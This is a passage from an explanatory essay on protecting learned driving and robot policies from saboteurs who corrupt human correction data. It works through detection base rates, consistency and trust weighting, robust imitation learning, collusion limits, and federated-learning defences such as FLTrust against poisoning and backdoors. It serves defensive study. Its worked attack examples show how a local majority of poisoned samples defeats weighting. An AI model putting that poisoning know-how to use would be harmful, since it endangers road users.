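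Suppose, though, that someone built a much better detector. It catches 90% of malicious operators and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones. Suppose also that one operator in 1,000 is malicious, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, since nobody has published a real figure. Among 100,000 operators:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

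The share of flagged operators who are malicious is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the flagged operators are honest, even though the detector correctly classifies 95% of honest operators and 90% of malicious ones. Overlooking how rare malicious operators are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about systems that detect computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance.

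Catching more saboteurs would hardly help. A detector that caught all 100 would raise the share from 1.8% to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| Honest operators wrongly flagged | Number per 100,000 operators | Share of flagged operators who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

Computer security researchers have worked on this problem for decades, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still have false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reach one in a thousand. Those rates are for computer activity, so they are only a rough guide to what is possible with drivers or robot operators.

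A company could wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time rules as an alternative to responding to every alarm. If the detector tested each operator twice and the results were independent, it would flag 81 malicious operators and about 250 honest ones both times. The malicious share of operators flagged every time would rise to 24%, and to 85% with a third test.

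But the results of repeated tests would not be independent, because a driver who likes to brake late will probably do so next month too. In the worst case, the detector would flag the same 4,995 honest people every time, so repeating the test would achieve nothing. Calibrating the detector to each operator's habits might reduce this problem.

What a company can do with the results depends on how many operators it has. In a training centre with 200 workers and one saboteur, the detector would flag about ten honest people and probably the saboteur. A supervisor could review samples of each flagged worker's recordings by hand. If each of Tesla's 1.74 million subscriptions belonged to a different driver, the same detector would flag about 87,000 honest people. If one driver in 100,000 were malicious, about one flagged driver in 5,600 would be a saboteur.

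## Does weighting by consistency limit the damage?

A company that can't identify its malicious operators could still try to reduce their influence by giving each correction a consistency weight, which falls when an operator's actions disagree with those of other operators or with a trained model. If the company wrongly gives an honest operator's corrections a low weight, it loses some useful data, but it doesn't accuse or fire anyone. The method works only if agreement is a good sign that an action was right, and malicious operators may be able to coordinate so that their actions agree.

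### Methods that expect mistakes

Statisticians have inferred reliability from agreement for decades. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often individual observers make errors in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority view. It then alternates between estimating each observer's error rates from the current answers and re-estimating the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem to make fewer errors.

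For yes-or-no questions, suppose that each observer has a fixed error rate ε and makes mistakes independently of the others. The best way to combine their answers is then a vote with these weights, a standard result that Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, build on:

weight = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

Someone who is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41, so one careful observer can outvote five careless ones. This is sensible when mistakes are independent, because five people who are each wrong 40% of the time will all be wrong at once only about 1% of the time.

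This formula would give a selective saboteur a high weight. An operator who acts correctly in 199 situations out of 200 and sabotages the other one has an error rate of 0.5% and gets a weight of 5.3. In the sabotaged situation, that operator would outvote two honest people with error rates of 10%. Kleindessner and Awasthi point out that the standard model excludes most kinds of collusion, because it assumes that a person's error rate doesn't depend on the question.

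Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, applied the same idea to policies. Their method, ILEED, learns one policy from several demonstrators while estimating how expert each of them is. When the demonstrators choose from a fixed list of actions, it assumes that

probability of an action = ρ × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

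where ρ is the demonstrator's expertise. With ρ = 1 the demonstrator follows the best policy, and with ρ = 0 the demonstrator picks actions at random. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise levels together until the recorded actions become as probable as possible.

In one simulated test, an agent had to cross a grid full of obstacles. One of the ten demonstrators acted almost perfectly and the other nine almost entirely at random. Behaviour cloning scored 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, and ILEED scored 0.91. ILEED's gains were smaller with real people. Six operators of varying skill had recorded themselves controlling a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod, and the researchers trained on seven mixtures of their recordings. ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of attempts on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of behaviour cloning. When the training data included everyone's recordings,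 both methods succeeded in 78.0% of attempts.

ILEED can pick out one expert among nine incompetent demonstrators because the nine act randomly, so their actions don't match. If all nine had made the same wrong move, ILEED would have rated them as experts.

### The majority at one bend

In the earlier stop-sign example, five honest samples brake at −4 m/s² and 25 malicious samples don't brake, so a learner that averages them brakes at only about −0.67 m/s². A consistency rule that compared these 30 samples would find the honest ones in the minority. If it cut their weight to 0.2, the learned acceleration would be

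a = (5 × 0.2 × −4 + 25 × 0) / (5 × 0.2 + 25) ≈ −0.15 m/s²

From 54 km/h, the car would need about 731 metres to stop instead of 169.

A weight of 0.2 is realistic for this case. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a well-known rule for combining numbers supplied by many workers, called CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data). It begins with equal weights and repeats two steps:

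1. Set the estimate to the weighted average of the workers' values.
2. Set each worker's weight to ln(D / d), where d is the worker's squared distance from the estimate and D is the sum of these distances over all workers.

If each of the 30 samples counts as a separate worker, an honest sample has about 0.36 times the weight of a malicious one after the first round and 0.24 times after the second, and the ratio then settles at 0.20. Each round moves the estimate towards the malicious majority, which makes the honest minority look even less reliable in the next round.

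The same rule works well where honest samples dominate. This table compares the bend with two imaginary places that have more honest data, using a weight of 0.2 for whichever side is in the minority:

| Place | Honest samples | Malicious samples | Acceleration with equal weights | Acceleration with consistency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign past the bend | 5 | 25 | −0.67 m/s² (stops in 169 m) | −0.15 m/s² (731 m) |
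| Stop sign on a busier road | 25 | 5 | −3.33 m/s² (34 m) | −3.85 m/s² (29 m) |
| Ordinary junction | 475 | 25 | −3.80 m/s² (30 m) | −3.96 m/s² (28 m) |

The attacker supplies as many false samples at the ordinary junction as at the bend, but does little harm there even with equal weights. The weighting does the most harm at the bend, where the car most needs protection.

ILEED would make the same mistake if it used only the data from the bend. Suppose the only choices are to brake or not to brake. If braking is right, ILEED has to treat the 25 malicious samples as random choices that happened to match, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁵. If not braking is right, it has to treat only the five honest samples that way, with a probability of 1 in 2⁵. The data are about a million times more probable under the second explanation, so ILEED would rate the honest drivers as the incompetent ones.

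CRH and similar rules assume that workers are well-meaning but noisy, and Fang and colleagues show that even a small malicious group can exploit this. They used a dataset in which 38 people rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per document. They then added malicious workers and used a program to calculate the ratings that would do the most harm. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the attack caused an average error of 93.69 under CRH. This error is a squared distance, so it corresponds to a typical shift of about ten points on the rating scale.

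They also propose two defences. One splits the workers into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of those averages. The other removes workers who have an unusually large influence on the result. Both greatly reduced the error in their tests. At the bend, though, most groups would contain mostly malicious samples, so the median would probably be malicious too.

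### Methods that allow for malice

Some methods do expect deliberately bad data. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, learn a weight for each demonstration along with the policy. The method relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are. Demonstrations that contradict one another force the policy to hedge between them, and this raises its entropy. In simplified form, the algorithm solves

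minimise over the weights w: the highest entropy of any policy that matches the weighted demonstrations

subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 for each demonstration, and all weights adding up to M

A policy matches the demonstrations if it has the same average features, as in the method that Alipanah attacked. M is the number of demonstrations the engineers are prepared to trust. Because no weight can exceed 1, the algorithm must rely on at least M demonstrations. If the engineers set M to three and only two demonstrations are correct, the algorithm has to give a bad one some weight.

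In the first tests, the agent had to cross a five-by-five grid from corner to corner. Given two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, the algorithm divided all the weight equally between the correct two, and the resulting policy was 83% accurate. Given two correct demonstrations and three random ones, it again gave no weight to the bad ones, and the policy was 92% accurate. Random demonstrations are easy to reject even when they are the majority, because they add so much entropy.

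Hussein and colleagues then used two classic control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a jointed arm. An expert program supplied the correct demonstrations. The researchers made the adversarial ones by changing the expert's actions; in the car task, they swapped two actions. The algorithm set the weight of the adversarial demonstrations to zero and performed as well as before, while behaviour cloning and two other methods got worse. Once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, all four methods produced policies that behaved almost at random.

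At the bend, the result would depend on M. Suppose each of the 30 samples counts as a very short demonstration. With M = 25, the algorithm could reach zero entropy by giving all the weight to the 25 malicious samples, and the car would never brake. With M = 5, the five honest samples would have zero entropy, but so would any five malicious ones, so minimizing entropy would not favor the honest set.

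Real demonstrations are longer, so an operator might drive correctly for ten minutes and sabotage only three seconds. A single weight for the whole recording would either keep the sabotage or discard ten minutes of good driving.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, work with individual samples instead. They assume that an adversary can replace a share ε of the samples with anything at all, as long as ε is below one half. Their algorithm, Robust Behavior Cloning, trains two policies against each other:

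1. Shuffle the samples and split them into small batches, each with at most 1/(3ε) samples.
2. In every batch, subtract the second policy's average loss from the first policy's average loss.
3. Find the batch with the median difference.
4. Adjust both policies to fit that batch better, then return to step 1.

The robot will use the first policy. Training keeps adjusting the second to find a better fit, so the first can do well only if it is hard to beat on a typical batch.

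The small batches limit the share of batches that bad samples can corrupt. If 60,000 samples, 10% of them corrupted, are split into 20,000 batches of three, the 6,000 corrupted samples can affect at most 6,000 batches, so at least 70% of the batches are clean. Because most batches are clean, the corrupted ones can't move the median outside the range of the clean ones, however extreme they are. One extreme value can, by contrast, move an ordinary average any distance.

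In practice, the method as described needs at least two thirds of the samples to be uncorrupted, which is stricter than the limit of one half suggests. If more than a third were corrupted, the condition on batch size would require each batch to contain less than one sample.

The researchers tested it on four simulated walking and running robots with up to 20% of the actions corrupted. They either pushed these actions to the limits of the robot's controls or replaced them with random ones. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, while the robust version performed nearly as well as behaviour cloning on clean data. The robust version took about 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's performance. With 15% of the actions corrupted, ordinary behaviour cloning still failed even with more data.

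These are strong results against corruption in general, but the researchers chose the corrupted samples at random, so clean samples would have outnumbered them in almost every part of each task. A saboteur would instead concentrate the corrupted samples in one place.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Noisy BC, an earlier method that repeatedly retrains a policy, each time weighting every sample by the probability that the previous policy gave to the recorded action. They warn that bad samples with a large weight can gain even more influence, while a genuine and informative sample can lose weight because the policy gave its action a low probability. At the bend, a policy that copied all 30 samples equally would brake with a probability of 1 in 6. That probability would fall to 1 in 26 after one round of reweighting and to 1 in 126 after two.

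Taking the median avoids this spiral, but it might not teach the car to brake. If the 25 malicious samples are the only bad ones among 10,000, batches can contain up to 133 samples, and most will contain no samples from the bend. A batch that contains one of the five honest samples might also have an unusual difference in loss, so the algorithm could skip it along with the batches that contain malicious samples. The car's behaviour at the bend would then depend on what it learned from similar places.

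### Honest overall, outnumbered locally

The guarantee for Robust Behavior Cloning has a similar gap. In simplified form, it states that with high probability

average of (distance between learned and expert policy)² ≤ constant × (log(number of candidate policies) / N + τ)

where N is the number of samples. The distance runs from 0, when the two policies choose actions with identical probabilities, to 1, when they never choose the same action. The average covers the situations that the expert visits, in proportion to how often the expert visits them. More data reduces the first term in the brackets. The second term, τ, depends partly on how well the optimisation went and partly on the corrupted share of the data, so extra data doesn't remove it.

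Suppose the bend makes up 0.1% of honest driving. A policy that always did the wrong thing there and copied the expert perfectly everywhere else would have an average squared distance of 0.001. A guarantee that the average is at most 0.01 would still hold if the policy were completely wrong at ten such places, so it would do little to protect the road worker.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that attackers can exploit this gap in practice. They poisoned image, text and tabular datasets to make a model fail on one group of similar examples but still work on the rest. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 126 poisoned examples caused a 74% error rate on the chosen group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to normal. The attack needs no trigger because ordinary members of the group set off the errors.

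Several existing defences, including methods that remove examples with a high loss, had limited success against these attacks. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, models that make local decisions are inherently vulnerable. One example is the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a case by its most similar training examples. If most of those neighbours are poisoned, the honest examples further away don't affect the result. A driving policy is usually a neural network that generalises more widely, so the proof doesn't establish what would happen at the bend, though the networks in the experiments were also vulnerable.

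Measuring each operator's consistency over their whole record wouldn't detect the attack. If a driver has contributed 5,000 samples and only 25 are malicious, 99.5% of the record is sound, so the driver's weight would hardly change and the car would still learn to brake at about −0.67 m/s². Measuring consistency only at the bend makes the damage worse, because it reduces the weight given to the honest drivers, and the car learns to brake at only −0.15 m/s².

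### Agreement by arrangement

Operators can also coordinate so that their inputs agree. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, studied this among online workers who answer yes-or-no questions. They assume most workers are honest but let the others use any strategy, including collusion.

The simpler method, the soft penalty, uses only questions on which workers disagree. On each one, a worker's penalty is 1 divided by the number of people who gave the same answer, and these penalties are averaged for each worker. If nine people answer yes and one answers no, the nine each get 1/9 and the dissenter gets 1. If five honest people answer one way and 25 colluding accounts answer the other, the honest people each get 1/5 and the colluders each get 1/25. A company that removed the workers with the highest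 penalties would remove all the honest ones first.

The second method, the hard penalty, gives a whole penalty to one person on each side of a dispute. It spreads these penalties as evenly as it can and then adds up each person's penalties. Colluders can no longer shrink a penalty by sharing it, so an account that attacks many questions tends to build up a high total. But a saboteur who causes a dispute at only one bend would receive a total of at most 1, and an honest driver with a long record of ordinary disagreements could easily receive more.

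Across five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with these methods improved the accuracy of standard ways of combining answers by 9.8% on average. This is good evidence that the methods find unreliable workers, but weaker evidence that they find saboteurs, since removing careless workers could account for the improvement.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method of this kind can do. Colluding accounts can copy the pattern of answers that a group of honest workers gave, but reverse every answer. The two groups then look like mirror images, and nothing in the answers shows which one is honest. If r honest workers answer each question and there are k malicious accounts, then in the worst case the attackers can spoil at least

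½ × (k / r, rounded down)

questions, even if the honest workers never make a mistake. With 100 malicious accounts and five honest answers per question, that is ten questions. With ten honest answers per question, it is five. The result applies to every rule that looks only at the answers and ignores who gave them.

Kleindessner and Awasthi tolerate nearly as many colluders as honest workers by examining how often each pair of people agrees. If two people make independent errors at rates ε₁ and ε₂, they should agree with probability

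1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂

Two people who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, should agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 95%, they are probably making the same mistakes. The method looks for a large group whose errors seem independent. It needs at least n/2 + 2 reliable people among n workers, or 17 out of 30. When exactly half are reliable, two opposite accounts of who is honest can fit the data equally well.

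This check works best when people collude often. Accounts that coordinate on only one question in 200 can change their rate of agreement by at most half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice among ordinary differences. The reliable majority is also required only across the whole workforce, so a fleet could easily meet the requirement while honest drivers were outnumbered at the bend.

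### The lone expert

Consistency rules can also discard good corrections. Suppose 20 drivers meet black ice and brake hard, while one experienced driver eases off and steers gently. A rule that favors agreement would reduce the weight of the experienced driver's response, which is the best one. ILEED found the lone expert in the obstacle test because the other demonstrators made different mistakes from one another. It would have much more trouble if the novices all shared one bad habit.

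Comparing corrections with a trained model has the same drawback. A company collects corrections because its policy handles some situations badly, so the most useful corrections may be those to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. A model that relied on recorded sensor signals could also reject an honest driver's braking, because in Wang and Zhou's clips the signals sometimes failed to show the vehicle ahead.

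Keeping surprising corrections lets in more sabotage, while discarding them slows the policy's improvement. No threshold avoids both problems, because a rare expert response and a malicious one can differ equally from the majority.

### Counting people and finding more of them

A company can reduce the attacker's advantage by counting operators instead of samples. The 25 malicious samples at the bend could all come from one takeover. If the company averaged each operator's samples and gave every operator one vote, there would be five honest votes and one malicious vote. The learned acceleration would be −3.33 m/s² with equal weights and −3.85 m/s² with the consistency rule, the same as on the busier road in the table. The attacker would need at least six accounts or accomplices to outnumber the honest drivers.

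Limiting each operator's influence on how a fault is corrected is probably the cheapest improvement, but the company has to know which recordings came from the same person. It would also lose some useful detail, because an operator who corrected the same fault in 50 different ways would have no more influence than someone who corrected it once.

Another option is to compare operators across similar situations. ILEED can do this by estimating each demonstrator's expertise separately for each situation, based on the skills the situation requires and how good the demonstrator is at each one. Beliaev and colleagues tested this with three simulated demonstrators, each an expert at one of three tasks and almost random at the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 across the tasks, while the policy that learned from all three scored 0.70. When all three demonstrators were experts at all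 three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

For the bend, this would mean borrowing evidence from other places. Suppose the fleet also has 95 honest samples of drivers braking at −4 m/s² for hand-held stop signs elsewhere. With the five from the bend, there are 100 honest samples and 25 malicious ones. The average is then −3.2 m/s², and giving the minority a weight of 0.2 improves it to −3.81 m/s².

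The benefit depends on choosing the right situations to compare. If the system groups the bend with empty bends, the drivers who brake for the road worker will look even more unusual. Local drivers may also slow down at one corner because they know about a hidden driveway, and evidence from similar-looking corners would wrongly count against them. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that useful descriptions of situations are hard to learn when demonstrators haven't explored every situation. They also haven't checked their situation-specific estimates against people's true expertise.

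Estimating someone's expertise from similar situations doesn't stop a patient saboteur either. Someone who handles all the other stop signs well will get a high estimate of expertise at stop signs, and that estimate will also apply to the one at the bend.

The most direct response is to collect more opinions where there are few. The limit that Jagabathula and colleagues prove shrinks as each question gets more honest answers. A company could look for places where most of the training weight comes from a handful of operators, and ask other people to watch those recordings and choose the right action.

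Saboteurs can form a majority at one bend, even if they are a tiny part of the workforce, because they can choose where to take over. The company should assign reviewers at random so that saboteurs can't also choose which recordings they review. If 1% of reviewers are malicious and the company picks five at random, the chance that at least three are malicious is about 1 in 100,000. If 10% are malicious, the chance is still less than 1%.

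Honest reviewers will still disagree, as the relabelling of Wang and Zhou's clips showed. They may also miss something the driver could see, such as ice on the road. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are different people acting independently, so it fails if one attacker controls many of the accounts.

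## Does weighting by trust limit the damage?

The limit that Jagabathula and colleagues proved applies to rules based only on people's answers, regardless of who gave them. A company usually knows something about its operators, so it could give each one a trust weight based on identity, vetting, track record or score on cases with known answers. A correction from a well-trusted operator would then count for more even if most of the other samples contradicted it.

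"Trust" has a different meaning in some robotics papers. Liu and colleagues say Sirius weights its samples by "approximated human trust", meaning the operator's trust in the robot. The weight doesn't depend on who made the correction, so in the earlier example, corrections from a careful veteran, a trainee and a saboteur would all get the same tenfold weight.

### How low would the weight have to be?

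At the stop sign past the bend, one attacker's 25 samples compete with one sample from each of five honest drivers. If each honest sample has a weight of 1 and each malicious sample has a weight of w, a learner that minimises the weighted squared error will settle on

a = −4 × 5 / (5 + 25w)

With equal weights, this gives the earlier −0.67 m/s². A weight of 0.2 on the malicious samples gives −2.0 m/s², and a weight of 0.05 gives −3.2 m/s². From 54 km/h, the car would stop in 169 metres with equal weights, 56 metres with a weight of 0.2, and 35 metres with a weight of 0.05.

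That is a large improvement, but it might not save the road worker. If the car starts braking 30 metres away, it would reach the worker at about 37 km/h when braking at −2.0 m/s², and at about 21 km/h when braking at −3.2 m/s². To stop in time, it would have to learn to brake at −3.75 m/s² or harder, which would require giving the malicious samples a weight of no more than about 0.013. A company suspicious enough of an operator to set a weight that low might as well delete the recordings.

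Only the ratio between the weights matters. If all six drivers are customers the company knows equally little about, they get the same weight and the car still learns −0.67 m/s². If the attacker is an established driver with a weight of 1 and the five honest drivers are newcomers with a weight of 0.2 each, the car learns −0.15 m/s², exactly as bad as under the consistency rule. Trust weights therefore help at the bend only if the company has good reason to trust the honest drivers much more than the attacker.

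### Testing operators on known cases

One way to get those grounds is to put people in situations where the right action is already known. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues did this with a driving simulator. Participants watched a car make 16 prepared drives, some successful and some not, and turned a games-console steering wheel to show how the car should steer. The first four drives were for practice. A path planner and a controller had already computed the best steering for each moment of a drive.

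A neural network compared the two and learned a short numerical description of each person's style, such as turning the wheel too far or reacting late. MIND MELD then used this description to adjust the person's later corrections:

adjusted steering = person's steering + predicted gap between it and the best steering

The network also used the person's steering just before and just after that moment to predict the gap. Unlike a trust weight, this method changes the correction instead of reducing its influence. A company could also turn the same test results into a trust weight that is lower when the errors are larger.

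The researchers trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others. The adjustments improved the new participants' steering labels by 37.6% in the calibration drives. Each new participant then taught a car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles, using MIND MELD, DAgger and behaviour cloning in random order. The MIND MELD car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the behaviour cloning car. Its advantage over DAgger was greater when the teacher tended to react late.

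Most participants were students and the task was simple, but the study is good evidence that known cases can make clumsy corrections more useful. But it had no malicious participants, and the method assumes that a person's mistakes are predictable and consistent from one task to the next. A saboteur could steer well in every calibration drive and then steer badly at one bend. MIND MELD would treat the false correction as a skilled driver's, and might even make the sabotage more precise, for instance by compensating for the driver's usual delay.

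This kind of calibration measures how people steer but not when they choose to take over. Schrum and colleagues suggest combining their method with HG-DAgger or EIL, which use that timing. A company that did so would also have to calibrate the timing, by showing people runs in which it already knew whether a takeover was necessary.

Operators would find it harder to behave well only for the test if they didn't know which cases were tests. A company could do this with remote operators by sending them an occasional simulated scene, but it could hardly do it to someone driving a real car. Even hidden tests might miss a selective saboteur. Suppose the company hides 50 tests among the work of the earlier saboteur, who acts wrongly in one situation out of 200, and draws them from the same mix of situations. The chance that at least one test covers the sabotaged situation is

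1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

and a single wrong answer in 50 would look like an honest mistake.

A company can also use known cases to coach honest operators. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot told people how to improve their demonstrations, and a second network estimated each person's style without known answers. The demonstrations improved, and the robot performed better on new tasks. Such coaching would let a company train its weaker operators instead of discounting their data. It would not help against a malicious operator, who already knows the right action.

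### Anchoring the learner to a vetted set

A company could carefully check a small dataset and use it to judge everything else, instead of testing every operator. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how much such a dataset can help when most of the remaining data may be false. It assumes that an unknown share α of the data is genuine and that an adversary can choose the rest.

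If α is one half or less, the false data can mirror the genuine data, as the colluding accounts described earlier could, so the data alone may not be enough to identify the right answer. It may still be possible to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list can be short because each answer on it must fit roughly a share α of the data, and the data can contain only about 1/α groups of that size. A few vetted examples can then settle which answer to use, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

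At the bend, α is one sixth, and the samples fall into two groups, one braking at −4 m/s² and the other not braking. A single vetted recording of a car braking for a road worker with a stop sign would favour the first group. The company could then discard the second group entirely, and the car would stop in 28 metres. None of the trust weights above does as well, because a weighted average always keeps some of the false samples' influence.

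The theorems cover a much tidier problem than training a driving policy. They assume convex losses, whose graphs are shaped like a single bowl, whereas the loss of a neural network can have many separate valleys. The guarantees also become weaker as the genuine data become scarcer. When the task is to estimate an average, the bound on the error is proportional to

√(log(2/α) / α)

which is about 2.3 times as large when one sixth of the data is genuine as when half is. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), which looks for more accurate methods, notes that the lists from earlier algorithms had low accuracy, and that this limited what a learner could do with a small vetted set.

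An attacker could also drive much like the honest drivers, for example by braking at −3 m/s² instead of refusing to brake. In theory this does little harm, because false data that resemble the genuine data can only slightly shift what the car learns. But on the road, a car that learned to brake at −3 m/s² would need over nine metres more to stop than one that learned from the honest drivers.

The vetted examples also have to come from the same distribution as the genuine data, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. If one situation in 1,000 resembles the bend, a random vetted set of 100 examples has about a 10% chance of including one. The company would need almost 3,000 examples to raise that chance to 95%. It could add rare situations on purpose, but then the vetted set would no longer have the same mix as the rest of the data.

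### What FLTrust measured

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, turned the idea of a vetted set into a practical defence for federated learning. In federated learning, many devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own data. They send only the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server, which combines them. FLTrust also trains a copy on a vetted set held by the server, and then, in each round:

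1. Compares the direction of each device's update with that of the vetted update.
2. Gives the device a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. Rescales every device's update to the same size as the vetted one.
4. Averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Rescaling the updates stops a device from gaining influence by sending an enormous one.

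Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of smartphone movement data, with 100 vetted examples and 20% of the devices malicious. Attacks meant to cause general errors, including one designed against FLTrust, never raised the error rate more than four percentage points above that of ordinary averaging without an attack. A backdoor attack succeeded in at most 3% of cases, whereas under ordinary averaging it worked every time on several of the datasets. The untrusted data still helped, since a model trained on the vetted examples alone had an error rate of 21% on one set of handwritten digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

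How well FLTrust resisted attack depended heavily on the mix of vetted examples. On those digits, the attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits, when 80% of the vetted examples showed the same digit. With a representative vetted set, the same attack left the error rate at 6%. *XFED* (2026) also found that FLTrust was less accurate and easier to attack with a lopsided vetted set. A vetted set of mostly calm motorway driving could have the same weakness.

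FLTrust comes with a proof that the final model stays within a certain distance of the best one however many devices are malicious. Like the earlier theorems, the proof assumes a convex loss and vetted data from the right distribution. The permitted distance shrinks as the vetted set grows but increases with the number of adjustable values in the model, and a driving network has millions.

The backdoor in those experiments relied on oversized updates, which is just what the rescaling prevents. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, ran a test that is closer to the case of a malicious operator. Their ten simulated participants trained a model to recognise sketches, and the malicious ones could only corrupt their own data. They added a trigger to 20% of their sketches and left the rest alone. FLTrust used 1,000 vetted sketches:

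| Malicious participants | Their share of the influence, ordinary averaging | Their share, FLTrust | Backdoor success, ordinary averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust greatly weakened the backdoor when some participants were honest. But it never gave a malicious participant a score of zero, because most of that participant's data were clean and its update was mostly similar to the vetted one. With five malicious participants, the backdoor was still slowly strengthening when training ended. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each experiment once, used attackers who did not adapt to the defence, and took the vetted sketches from the same source as the test sketches, which favoured FLTrust.

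Other studies have found similar gaps in trust weighting. *FoggyTrust* (2026) calculates trust scores within small groups of devices, but its improvements did not extend to false labels on two image datasets. Updates learned from wrong labels can look plausible and agree with one another. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) showed that malicious updates can keep high trust scores for many rounds while their small effects add up.

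### Adapting it to interventions

A fleet that collects recordings centrally could still use FLTrust's scores, but it would have to group the recordings by operator and calculate the update that each operator's corrections would cause. The harder problem is that FLTrust gives each update a single score, and a selective saboteur's update is mostly good.

Suppose an update has only two parts, one for ordinary driving and one for the bend. The vetted set pushes the policy 10 units towards better ordinary driving and 1 unit towards braking at the bend, and an honest driver's corrections do the same. The attacker's corrections push it 10 units towards better ordinary driving and 1 unit away from braking. The attacker's trust score is then

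(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.98

compared with 1 for the honest driver. The vetted set contains the right answer for the bend, yet the attacker loses only 2% of the trust. If the system scored the bend separately, the cosine would be −1 and the attacker's corrections there would count for nothing.

Scoring each kind of situation separately would also let the company add rare cases to the vetted set without distorting the scores for everything else. But someone would have to decide which situations belong together and check enough examples of each kind. Honest corrections vary so much that a good but unusual one could conflict with a handful of vetted examples.

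The company could also ask many people to rate recordings, and rate a few randomly chosen ones itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that this can work even if most of the raters are malicious and collude. The reliable raters need to make independent errors and roughly agree with the company about which recordings are better. Their ratings will then be similar enough to form a large group, and the company can use its own ratings to tell that group from any large groups of malicious raters. Neither the company nor any one rater has to do more work as the number of raters grows, provided that the number of recordings grows no faster.

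By the paper's formulas, however, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many ratings from the manager and 16 times as many from each rater. The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items, so a few terrible recordings could still get through. And it depends on giving raters random items, whereas drivers choose where to take over. The method would therefore work better for people who review corrections than for people who make them.

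### Caps and extra accounts

A cap of one sample per operator works like the one-vote rule described earlier: the car learns to brake at −3.33 m/s² at the bend, and nobody has to judge who is trustworthy. An attacker with five accounts, however, can contribute five samples, which brings the figure back to −2.0 m/s². This table compares the cap with trust weights:

| Rule at the bend | Honest weight | Malicious weight | Learned acceleration | Stopping distance |
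|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no cap | 5 | 25 | −0.67 m/s² | 169 m |
| Malicious samples weighted 0.2 | 5 | 5 | −2.0 m/s² | 56 m |
| Malicious samples weighted 0.05 | 5 | 1.25 | −3.2 m/s² | 35 m |
| One sample per operator | 5 | 1 | −3.33 m/s² | 34 m |
| One sample per operator, attacker has five accounts | 5 | 5 | −2.0 m/s² | 56 m |
| Same, with the five accounts weighted 0.2 | 5 | 1 | −3.33 m/s² | 34 m |
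| No cap, honest newcomers weighted 0.2, trusted attacker | 1 | 25 | −0.15 m/s² | 731 m |
| One sample per operator, honest newcomers weighted 0.2, trusted attacker | 1 | 1 | −2.0 m/s² | 56 m |

The cap matters most in the last two rows, where the company trusts the wrong person. It can't prevent that mistake, but it stops a trusted attacker from multiplying the harm by supplying 25 samples. Even against a single account, the cap doesn't bring the stopping distance below 30 metres. Getting below 30 metres would take 15 honest drivers for every malicious vote.

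Caps and trust weights work well together because each covers a weakness of the other. An attacker can easily evade a cap by using extra accounts, but a company can give new accounts little weight until they earn more. Trust weights are dangerous when a trusted person turns malicious, but a cap limits the damage that person can do.

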